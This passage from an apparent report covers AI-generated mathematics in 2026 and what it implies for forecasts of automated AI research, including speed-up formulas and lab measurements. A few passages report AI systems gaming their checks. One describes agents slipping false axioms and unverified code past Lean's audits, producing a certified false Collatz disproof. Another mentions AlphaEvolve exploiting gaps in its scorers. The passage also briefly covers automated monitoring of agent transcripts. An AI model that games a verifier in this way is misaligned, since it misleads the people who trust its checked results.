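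Chen and colleagues got more promising results by widening the range of proposals. The best random rule beat the model's best rule in nearly half the trials. Adding the random rules to the model's rules significantly improved the final choice for scheduling, but made little difference or did slight harm for vehicles. Georgiev and colleagues similarly found that AlphaEvolve sometimes did better when a cheap model contributed alongside an expensive one. But the language model in the November experiment had only half a billion parameters, tiny by 2026 standards, so its losses to random rules may reflect the weakness of that model more than of language models in general.

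The stress test did help when the roadside units were busier. In the main experiment, where the units used 4% of their capacity, the strict verifier made the chosen rules slightly worse. At 22% to 23% it made them better, presumably because a rule that fails under pressure does more damage when there is less spare capacity. Chen and colleagues noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, and have registered two further experiments to test it and the benefit of mixing proposals.

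## AI-generated mathematics in 2026

In 2026 AI systems began to answer open mathematical questions faster than mathematicians could read the answers. The problems came from mathematicians' existing lists, and Lean could check some of the proofs without a referee. This makes it easier than in most fields to see which parts of evaluation still needed people and how long those parts took.

### Google DeepMind and the Erdős problems

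The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems in his papers. Thomas Bloom has collected them on a website since 2023. The site listed 1,179 problems and marked 483 as solved at the time of *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026), which reports an attempt to solve the rest. The site's label "open" means little more than that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution without finding one.

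Between 2 and 9 December 2025, the team ran a Google DeepMind research agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that were open at the time. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and has a component that checks them. Mathematicians then graded the answers that passed this check.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own check | 212 |
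| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and answering the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new | 5 |

Most of the 50 correct but irrelevant answers came from ambiguous terms. For example, "convolution" can mean an additive convolution or a Dirichlet convolution. Both combine two sequences by multiplying pairs of terms and adding up the products, but the positions in each pair add up to a fixed number in the first and multiply to give it in the second. Bloom's site explains its conventions, but Aletheia had not received the explanation. In other cases the written problem was wrong. Aletheia found a correct and non-trivial solution to problem 75 as Erdős had stated it in a paper, and a proof checker would have accepted it, but outside experts pointed out that Erdős's statement was flawed.

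Eight of the 13 relevant answers were already in the literature. Aletheia found five of these published solutions itself. For the other three, it wrote a proof and people later found an earlier one. A passing remark in a 1981 paper had answered Problem 1089, though the paper's authors seem not to have noticed that they had solved an Erdős problem. Problem 397 was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Language models may have learned such solutions in training and reproduced them without credit, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism".

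Checking the literature and the intended meaning took longer than checking the proofs. The initial graders, most of whom were not specialists in the relevant fields, quickly cut the list to 27 candidates. A smaller group of specialists examined these and consulted outsiders when unsure whether a result was new. Aletheia ran for a week, and the team, which included 18 people who contributed mathematics, finished its paper about seven weeks later, though some of that time went into writing. The final checks reduced the count of new results from nine to five, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a survey from November, gives it as four.

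The team's experts judged none of the five important enough for its own research paper, and some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. The best, problem 1051, did lead to a paper after mathematicians and AI systems generalised the result together.

The team could not have graded the output without Aletheia's own check, but they graded every answer that passed it. Extra graders could therefore only have gone back to the 488 problems without a passing answer. The check may have rejected good answers to some of those problems, but nobody knows how many. The main limit on this run was how few worthwhile answers Aletheia produced.

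The study also shows that scarce expert time was a problem before AI arrived. Feng and colleagues think the right expert could easily have solved any of the problems Aletheia answered, and that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure. Aletheia examined some of the problems that no expert had found time for.

### OpenAI's release of 6 October

OpenAI began with a much smaller release on 1 August 2026, when it published results on ten open problems, with Lean proofs for all ten. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that OpenAI staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and that the company takes responsibility for their correctness.

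Two months later, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) adds that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. On that estimate, all 372 together cost less than $400,000, excluding failed attempts.

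Many of the model's attempts failed. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI released results on 372 of them, or about 9%, and claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases for another 27%. For the remaining nine-tenths of the 4,000 problems, the limit was still the model's ability to generate results.

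Fewer than half of the results had formal proofs. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report by The Verge, counts 300 formally proved main results from 719 manuscripts, or 42%. DeMillo and Lipton count 162 papers, but they may have been counting something else, since 162 is about the same share (44%) of the 372 problems. OpenAI said it would add more formal proofs as it obtained them.

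The first corrections came the next day, 7 October, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 more papers that had needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

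After four days, people had found faults in 17 of the 722 papers, or about 2%, but this figure depended heavily on how many papers they had managed to read. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used an AI reviewer to check 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem. The reviewer found non-trivial mistakes in all 11, which human experts confirmed, though the main conclusions all survived revision. A paper with the right conclusion can therefore still need careful reading before anyone builds on its individual steps.

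Some of the papers build on one another. One manuscript in the release concerns whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions, a variant of a problem David Hilbert posed in 1900. Its argument depends on two other new results from the release, and nobody had confirmed either of them by 10 October. If each of the three papers independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 86%. A reader who wants to rely on the manuscript's conclusion has to check all three.

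A Lean proof removes that uncertainty if the formal statement matches the original problem. By 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the statements matched for the whole release. Four-fifths of Aletheia's correct answers had not matched the original problem. The October results probably matched more often, because many of the problems were well known and mathematicians had stated them more carefully.

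The manuscripts were also hard to read. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a senior colleague found the solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin" (passage highlighted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer, 2026). Mathematicians may find AI proofs unfamiliar even when they are clearly written. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) had AI models prove the propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, and compared which earlier propositions each proof relied on. Two AI proofs of the same proposition resembled each other almost twice as much as either resembled Euclid's. Changing the prompt made little difference, and the AI proofs were more likely to diverge from Euclid's when a proposition was complex.

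### Riemann and Yang–Mills

The most striking paper in the October release concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in the strip of complex numbers with real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that their real parts all equal 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof excludes a quarter of the strip. Earlier mathematicians had excluded only a sliver at each edge that gets thinner as the imaginary part grows. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reported that the result stunned leading mathematicians. Frank Calegari, who had been dismissive of the Ramanujan Machine, called it "a very strong intermediate result" that nobody had expected without a proof of the full hypothesis.

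Mathematicians could find out whether the theorem was true without reading the 199-page paper. The formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function that was already in Mathlib, so a number theorist can check the statement in minutes. Someone outside OpenAI also reran the Lean proof. Mathematicians had wanted such a result for more than a century, so nobody had to judge whether it was interesting.

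An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself followed in November. Its Lean archive has about 17 million lines, roughly 34 times as many as the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. Reading it at one line every ten seconds would take a person more than 20 working years. The length hardly affects the work of checking correctness, since the hypothesis is as easy to state as the October theorem, but it does make it harder to understand why the hypothesis is true.

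The other case is Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the carriers of the strong nuclear force. On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that the pure quantum version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November.

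Asking experts about a proof that a computer has already checked makes sense because "well defined" is much harder to formalise than a statement about zeros. A quantum field theory has to meet a list of conditions, and somebody has to judge whether the formal conditions match what physicists and mathematicians wanted. In the committee's report, Douglas, Gross and colleagues also made a judgement that Lean cannot make, that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. The specialists on the Erdős project had likewise spent much of their time tracing earlier work.

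The Yang–Mills committee reached its verdict within about five weeks, whereas the referees took almost four years to review the proof of the Kepler conjecture and never certified it. The two proofs differ in many ways, but it greatly helped the Yang–Mills committee that it did not have to verify every step by hand.

### DeMillo and Lipton on human attention

DeMillo and Lipton saw the October release as confirmation of the argument they had made with Alan Perlis in 1979. The new version runs roughly as follows:

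1. A proof becomes part of mathematics only after people have read it, criticised it and put it to use.
2. People have a limited amount of attention for this.
3. AI has cut the cost of producing a proof to almost nothing, while verifying it, absorbing it and judging its value remain expensive.
4. Proof checkers do not solve the problem, because they leave the definitions unexamined, may contain bugs, and cannot make a proof useful to people.
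5. A mass release therefore either draws mathematicians away from their own work or leaves the good results buried among the rest.

DeMillo and Lipton fear that an AI system will write a subtly wrong definition and then correctly prove a theorem about it. Euler's formula for solids is a good historical example of the difficulty with definitions. Euler found that the vertices, edges and faces of a solid satisfy *V* − *E* + *F* = 2. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, which gives 2. But a cube with a smaller cubical hollow inside has twice as many of each, which gives 4, and a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0. Mathematicians took about a century to work out which solids the formula covers.

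This is a real danger, but as with the four-colour theorem, checking time depends on the definitions, not on the length of the proof. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a history of proof and peer review, replies that the 1979 paper was right that acceptance is social but wrong about where the social process would lead. Mathematicians now trust the checker to verify the steps and argue about whether the formal statement is the right one, which for the zeta function they can check by reading nine lines.

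DeMillo and Lipton have newer evidence for their doubts about the checkers. In 2026 AI agents found ways to get false axioms and unverified code past Lean's auditing commands. In one widely publicised case, Lean certified a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that you always reach 1 if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1. Nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted the disproof. DeMillo and Lipton point out that a single false statement in a shared library can be used to prove anything, so a hidden flaw could undermine every proof that depends on it.

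Bugs in a proof checker are unusually easy to correct once people find them. A computer can recheck every old proof with the fixed program, whereas a journal cannot send fifty years of papers back to its referees. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture was bound to attract suspicion, but a false lemma in an obscure field might not. The risk is greater with automated provers, because a system that searches hard for anything the checker will accept may find a bug before it finds a proof. Important formal proofs should therefore go through several checkers with as little shared design as possible.

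The claim that an unreadable proof has no use is the weakest part of the argument. Many theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and once a proof of it exists, anyone can use those theorems without that assumption, even if they don't understand the proof. Four other papers in the October release already cited the new result about the zeta function. DeMillo and Lipton reply that such conditional theorems were valuable anyway and that nobody systematically goes back to remove the assumption. The theorems do have mathematical value either way, but a person who wants to use one needs to know whether the assumption is true.

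They have a stronger case when they say that people learn techniques from proofs. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, welcomes OpenAI's results but expects that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in the 372 papers if they understood them. He notes that the alternative is to leave the understanding and the applications to AI as well. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that one mathematician finds the proofs badly written but readable, and expects the bad writing to be temporary. He worried more that the institutions that help people digest mathematics might disappear before anything replaces them.

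A release also doesn't have to take up anyone's attention. DeMillo and Lipton complain that OpenAI expects mathematicians to serve as its "unpaid, subservient content moderators", but they also insist that nobody is obliged to read the papers. Aaronson is impatient with a statement from the Association for Human Mathematics protesting that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done", and he imagines G. H. Hardy saying the same to Ramanujan.

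Machine-generated papers may harm the field even if nobody reads them. DeMillo and Lipton cite Terence Tao's warning that undigested machine solutions discourage people from looking for other routes to a result. A graduate student is unlikely to spend three years on a problem that a machine has already solved, even if a human proof would explain much more.

The argument that human evaluation limits automated research fits the manuscripts without Lean proofs well. Mathematicians would have had many more results they could rely on in October if more specialists had been available to check the manuscripts, but not if there had simply been more papers of the same kind. For results with a formal proof and a short, familiar statement, checking correctness is largely no longer a bottleneck, though people still have to attribute the results and understand them.

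DeMillo and Lipton propose that companies submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable ones, and send someone to explain the result and answer questions. They ask for one interesting theorem instead of 722 manuscripts. Companies would then have to select which results to present, and would risk their reputations if a result proved wrong. Useful but unglamorous results might never appear. OpenAI consulted an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study before its release, and has promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results. These would bring more attention to AI results, but only to the ones OpenAI chooses.

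### Using AI to check papers

Software can also reduce the number of bad papers that reach experts. Tim Gehrunger's figures on Proofs and Prompts come from a study in which GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from preprints and searched for counterexamples. The researchers then had each counterexample verified and graded by severity.

| Worst problem found | 656 preprints, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 preprints, August and September 2026 |
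|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Wording fails in an edge case, but the intent is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 6.0% | 1.5% |

The share of papers with an easily repaired error fell from about 200 in 656 to 22 in 137, a drop too large to be due to chance. Gehrunger thinks the most likely explanation is that authors had begun to run AI checks before posting. Another explanation he gives is that AI models may have more trouble finding errors in arguments that AI helped to write. Authors acknowledged using AI in more than a quarter of preprints from the later months. The method also relies on counterexamples, which can expose a false theorem but not a faulty proof of a true one. It could easily have missed the errors in the 11 OpenAI preprints, whose main conclusions were right.

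Nie and colleagues designed OSVerify, a filter that inspects the proof itself. They assume that discarding a discovery is worse for an expert than reading one more bad paper. The filter should therefore reject as many invalid solutions as possible while rejecting at most a small, fixed share of valid ones, such as 5%.

The obvious approach is to ask a language model many times whether a proof is correct and count the votes. Extra votes soon stop helping, because the model keeps overlooking the same errors. OSVerify instead separates finding a possible error from deciding whether it is real:

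1. A model splits the solution in two, then splits each half again. It looks for errors in the whole solution and in each piece, with the full text available throughout.
2. For each suspected error, a second model decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. It makes this decision 16 times.
3. The solution's score is the share of "serious" verdicts for its worst suspected error.
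4. OSVerify rejects the solution if the score is above a threshold.

The second model's task is easier than judging the whole proof, because the place to check is already identified. Nie and colleagues also trained a version of this model on examples of serious and harmless errors.

They tested the method on two sets of competition problems, Putnam100 and Hard2Verify, and on research problems from First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes First Proof as a set of ten problems in specialised fields, for which correctness is hard to establish without expert review. The filters had no access to Lean or to the known solutions. Let *p* be the share of candidates that are valid, *r* the share of invalid ones that the filter rejects and *m* the share of valid ones that it wrongly rejects. For each valid solution that gets through, an expert has to read on average:

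1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *m*)) candidates

In the running example *p* is 0.02, so without a filter an expert reads 50 candidates for each good one. The table applies the formula to the rejection rates that Nie and colleagues measured with the model gpt-oss-120b, when *m* was at most 5%.

| Test | No filter | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 50 | 33 | 16 | 6 |
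| Hard2Verify | 50 | 17 | 9 | 10 |
| First Proof | 50 | 34 | 23 | 20 |

Across the three tests, OSVerify sent experts 46% fewer invalid candidates than voting did, and 57% fewer with training. The improvement was smallest on research problems, where experts need it most. The filter may do somewhat worse in practice, because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the test's own valid solutions. However, they used weak models to imitate problems too hard for the model doing the checking.

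With stronger models, OSVerify has been useful in real research. It found a mistake that people and 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had missed in a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory question that had been open for over 50 years. Nie and colleagues also connected OSVerify to a problem-solving program so that it could reject bad attempts during the search. The combined system proved three open statements in relative Langlands duality, and experts confirmed the proofs.

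Even a perfect filter of this kind would have left the Erdős team's experts with 63 correct answers to examine to find the five that were relevant and new. By removing all 137 incorrect answers, it would have reduced the number of candidates per new result from 40 to about 13.

Experts can do some of this remaining work before a run. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) selected 68 open Erdős problems in advance for their interest and difficulty, gave AI systems a budget of $300 per problem, and formally verified every solution in Lean. Selecting the problems took the same effort however many systems attempted them, and any verified solution was worth having. The approach works only where someone has already asked a good question. The paper quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it.

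## What the record implies for forecasts of automated AI research

AI has begun to transform mathematics, but forecasters disagree about how soon it will do the same for capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more capable. If AI did most of that work, each system could help build a better successor, which could speed up the research again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for the fully automated version of this process. The company does not consider it inevitable and thinks it would require enough computing power. The pace of research would also depend on how much work was left to people, and much of that work might be evaluation.

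### The speed-up formula

Suppose people keep a share *h* of the work on a project, measured by how long it used to take, and AI does the rest *s* times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

*S* = 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs when several processors share only part of the work. Suppose a research project used to take 100 days, and people spent ten of them checking results. If AI does the other 90 days' work 50 times as fast, that work takes 1.8 days. The checking still takes ten days, so the project takes 11.8 days and the overall speedup, *S*, is about 8.5. If checking had taken only two of the 100 days, *S* would be about 25.

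| Share left to people | *s* = 10 | *s* = 50 | *s* = 1,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h* = 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| *h* = 0.10 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| *h* = 0.02 | 8.5 | 25 | 48 | 50 |

*S* stays below 1/*h* however fast AI becomes. With *h* at 0.10, raising *s* from 50 to 1,000 increases *S* only a little, while cutting *h* to 0.02 and leaving *s* at 50 triples it. Someone who expects AI to be very fast therefore needs a good estimate of *h* more than of *s*.

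Making research *S* times as fast speeds up AI progress by less than a factor of *S*, because companies also improve their systems by buying more computing power. If better algorithms account for two-fifths of progress and everything else continues at its old pace, making the work on algorithms 8.5 times as fast would make overall progress about four times as fast.

### When the human share changes

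The formula treats *h* as a constant, but managers can choose how much to check. Suppose a team gets 1,000 results a month, 5% of them wrong, and a person needs six minutes to check each one. Checking everything takes 100 hours and, if the checks are reliable, catches all 50 errors. Checking a random fifth takes 20 hours and misses about 40 errors, but it still saves time overall if each missed error causes less than two hours of extra work later. In general, skipping a check saves time when an error would cause less extra work than the checking time per result divided by the error rate. That may be true of an error in a small experiment that someone will soon repeat, but not of a bug in a training run that costs millions of dollars.

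Researchers at OpenAI can no longer follow most of their agents' work closely. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. A researcher who spent the whole workday supervising would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work.

AI can also take over the checking, which removes it from *h*. Anthropic already relies on software for most of its monitoring of agents. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), this software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look and passes about 50 of them to people. The software looks for dangerous behaviour, not errors in research results, and these figures do not show how much it misses. But a company that accepts this arrangement for dangerous actions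 may well accept it for research results.

The human share can grow too. OpenAI staff complained to interviewers about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. Suppose AI output gets so much worse that people have to read five times as much for each result they accept. Checking that used to take ten days of a 100-day project would then take 50. Even if AI still did the rest 50 times as fast, *S* would fall from 8.5 to about 1.9.

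Other scientists report a similar shift in where their time is needed. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They used most of that time for more research, and reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and strong demand for ways to verify AI output.

The formula also assumes that a project needs different kinds of work in fixed proportions. Thomas Kwa of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, has analysed what this would mean for programming, though some of his colleagues disagree with his model. If programmers spend half their time on coding and coding becomes instant, they can do at most twice as much of everything else, so they can use at most twice as much code. A company that produces far more code than that is either wasting some of it or using it to replace something scarcer.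 For example, researchers who can run experiments with very little effort could test many ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test.

### Research taste in forecasting models

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, treats much of evaluation as a skill AI can acquire. In its AI Futures Model, published in December 2025, AI first automates coding, which lets a company run experiments faster. AI then automates research taste, which in this model includes setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. The model multiplies the number of experiments by a factor for taste, so doubling that factor helps as much as doubling the number of experiments.

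Suppose one in 50 of an average researcher's experiments leads to an improvement, and one in ten of an excellent researcher's. The excellent researcher then gets five times as many improvements from the same computing power. If AI acquired that skill, a company would gain as much as if it had five times as many chips for its experiments.

In the model, AI's taste improves along with its other abilities, and once it matches the best researchers', nobody has to wait for a person's judgement. This is very different from assuming a fixed supply of reviewers' hours. The forecast would be too fast if companies kept people in charge anyway, either for safety or because they could not tell how good the AI's taste was.

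The evidence on AI's taste in research is mixed. The Stanford experiments of 2024 and 2025 found that language models' ideas looked better as proposals than they proved in practice. In interviews, OpenAI staff also criticised their agents' research judgement, but their accounts suggest that people's lead is shrinking. They credited people with the ideas they discussed from the development of GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their edge in ideas would last.

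The research group Epoch AI divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. A forecaster can estimate the human share of the work in each phase separately. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by these phases in August 2026, high-level planning was still a minimal part of it. That is limited evidence of human control, because a decision about what to work on may take only a sentence and lead to thousands of lines of code.

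### Computing power as a rival limit

AI researchers also have to wait for experiments to run, and smarter software cannot always shorten the wait. Let *k* be the share of the original time that goes on experiments nobody can speed up. The formula becomes

*S* = 1/(*h* + *k* + (1 − *h* − *k*)/*s*)

With *h* = 0.02, *k* = 0.20 and *s* = 50, *S* is about 4.2. Removing people entirely would raise it only to 4.6, while halving the wait for experiments would raise it to 7.3. In this example, automating all of a company's reviewing would make little difference.

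Tom Davidson, now at the research organisation Forethought, discussed several limits on automated research in an earlier talk, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*: diminishing returns to new ideas, the time it takes to retrain models from scratch, and the cost of experiments. All three would remain even if research needed no human evaluation. Davidson thought none of them decisive and saw a real possibility of dramatically faster progress despite them. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he argued that a shortage of computing power would probably not stop the acceleration in its early stages, partly because researchers could design better experiments and run smaller ones.

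In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from leading AI companies to estimate how easily extra researchers could make up for a shortage of computing power. The answer depended on how they measured the inputs. In one version of their analysis, companies could make the substitution fairly easily. In another, which accounted for how large the biggest training runs had become, extra researchers were almost no substitute. If the second version is right, adding millions of AI researchers without adding chips would probably do little to speed up research.

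Computing power appears to have been scarce at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. On 7 August the company restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Teams used about 85% of the freed chips for work on other models, so they evidently had other experiments they wanted to run. These may have been less valuable than the ones they replaced, but more of the chips would have stood idle if researchers had been too busy reviewing results to start anything new.

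### What the laboratories have measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, estimates how often agents complete research tasks without human intervention. According to The Rundown AI, the success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers also changed what they delegated, so part of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable tasks.

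Even at the October success rate of 46%, someone has to check which attempts worked. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and a failed attempt is useless. Delegating the task then takes the researcher half an hour, plus the full three hours in the 54% of cases where the agent fails. The average is 2.1 hours, so the researcher works about 1.4 times as fast. At the March success rate, the researcher would work only 7% faster. If checking took no time, the October agents would make the researcher almost 1.9 times as fast. If checking took more than about 1.4 hours, delegating would take longer on average than doing the task without an agent.

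Success also depended on the type of task. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed most of the complex coding tasks on software that serves models. The serving work is not obviously harder to check, since engineers can run the software, measure its speed and compare its output with the old version's. In this case, the agents' ability was probably a bigger limit than the time people had for review.

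OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about how much they valued the agents. The median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If a team's output is proportional to its size, that trade breaks even when agents make the remaining people about 1.7 times as productive. Respondents were only guessing about a hypothetical trade, but 1.7 is far below the speed-ups of 8.5 and 25 in the earlier examples.

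Google DeepMind found even less effect, reporting in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but its internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

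That 88% is not an estimate of *h*, because a change may count as needing a person whether the person wrote half the code or typed one line of guidance. If people spent a tenth as long on those changes as the work used to take, *h* would be about 0.10.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The situation may have changed since the October report, or he may have been using the term for any help that AI gives in building its successors. The October report is the better guide to the period it covered because it included measurements.

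Anthropic's figures suggest a much larger effect. Anthropic estimates that its AI model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's methods.

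METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data and interviews to examine whether this was making Anthropic faster. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. On that estimate, AI assistance alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

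Some forecasters had expected much less. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

A new training method invented by people could also make benchmark scores rise faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models do not explain METR's result very well, though, because METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and companies had already been releasing them for about a year of that period.

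METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is the most direct evidence about whether human evaluation was slowing Anthropic's research, but outsiders cannot examine it because, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The company also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, much of which had several plausible interpretations. METR's speed-up estimate came largely from tasks with clear answers, which need the least human judgement.

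### From mathematics to AI research

AI's progress in mathematics has persuaded some people that it will soon make similar progress in AI research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and one of his main reasons is how quickly AI advanced in mathematics.

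The writer Benjamin Todd reached a similar date by extrapolating Anthropic's figures. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Todd calculates that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The weakness of this method is that staff probably hand over the easiest work first, so the rise from 1% to 26% in six months does not show how long the last 26% will take.

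Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, expects full automation to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of AI improving AI, would make AI better than any human expert before 2029.

The comparison with mathematics is partly sound, because AI research also has scorers. Training loss measures how badly a model predicts text or other data, and a computer can mark the answers to many benchmarks. Companies already want lower loss, so nobody has to decide whether it is interesting. A system such as AlphaEvolve can search for faster code the same way it searches for mathematical objects.

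Tests cost far more in AI research, however. OpenAI published results on about 9% of the 4,000 mathematical problems it gave its model. At that rate, each result would cost about $11,000 if an attempt cost $1,000, and about $11 million if every attempt needed a $1 million training run.

Large runs are expensive, so researchers test ideas on small models first. Suppose 9 of 100 ideas would improve a large model, and cheap small-scale tests pass 7 of those and 9 of the 91 others. A company then needs 16 large runs to find seven improvements, at about $2.3 million per improvement. This works only if results on small models are a good guide to results on large ones. Some improvements fade as models grow, and others may appear only at a size that is too expensive to test often. Research taste would be most valuable for choosing which ideas to test in a large run.

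The scorers are also less reliable than a proof checker. A model can do well on a benchmark because the answers were in its training data, or because its developers trained it on very similar questions. A company that searches through thousands of training methods for the highest score will tend to find such shortcuts, just as AlphaEvolve exploited gaps in its scorers. Unlike a proof checker, which can be used on theorem after theorem, a benchmark stops being useful once models can answer nearly all of it. A person or an AI system then has to write a harder one and confirm that it measures something people want.

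A theorem also stays true when mathematicians combine it with other theorems, but two changes that each improve a model may work badly together, so researchers have to test the combination too. Twenty promising changes make 190 pairs, and testing every pair at $1 million each would cost $190 million.

Patel's argument is therefore strongest for the parts of AI research with quick, cheap tests, such as making code run faster or improving small models. It is weaker for decisions about the largest training runs and for abilities that no benchmark measures well. This difference alone does not support Erdil's later date, since better research taste could greatly reduce the number of expensive tests needed. But it means AI could transform mathematics several years before it fully automates AI research.

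### Which forecast parameters the older cases bear on

The earlier discovery systems provide some evidence about the quantities that forecasters have to estimate:

| Parameter | Evidence from the record | Effect on forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of results that people check | HR sent its conjectures to a theorem prover, and AlphaEvolve's users read few of its programs | Faster |
| Human time spent building scorers | AlphaEvolve's users repeatedly had to repair theirs | Slower |
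| Yield of the generator | Aletheia found five apparently new answers to 700 Erdős problems | Slower until generators improve |
| How easily AI learns research taste | A simple model could often tell which theorems mathematicians had singled out | Faster, if past choices are a good guide |
| Time and cost of experiments | A-Lab's furnaces limited how many compounds it could try | Slower |

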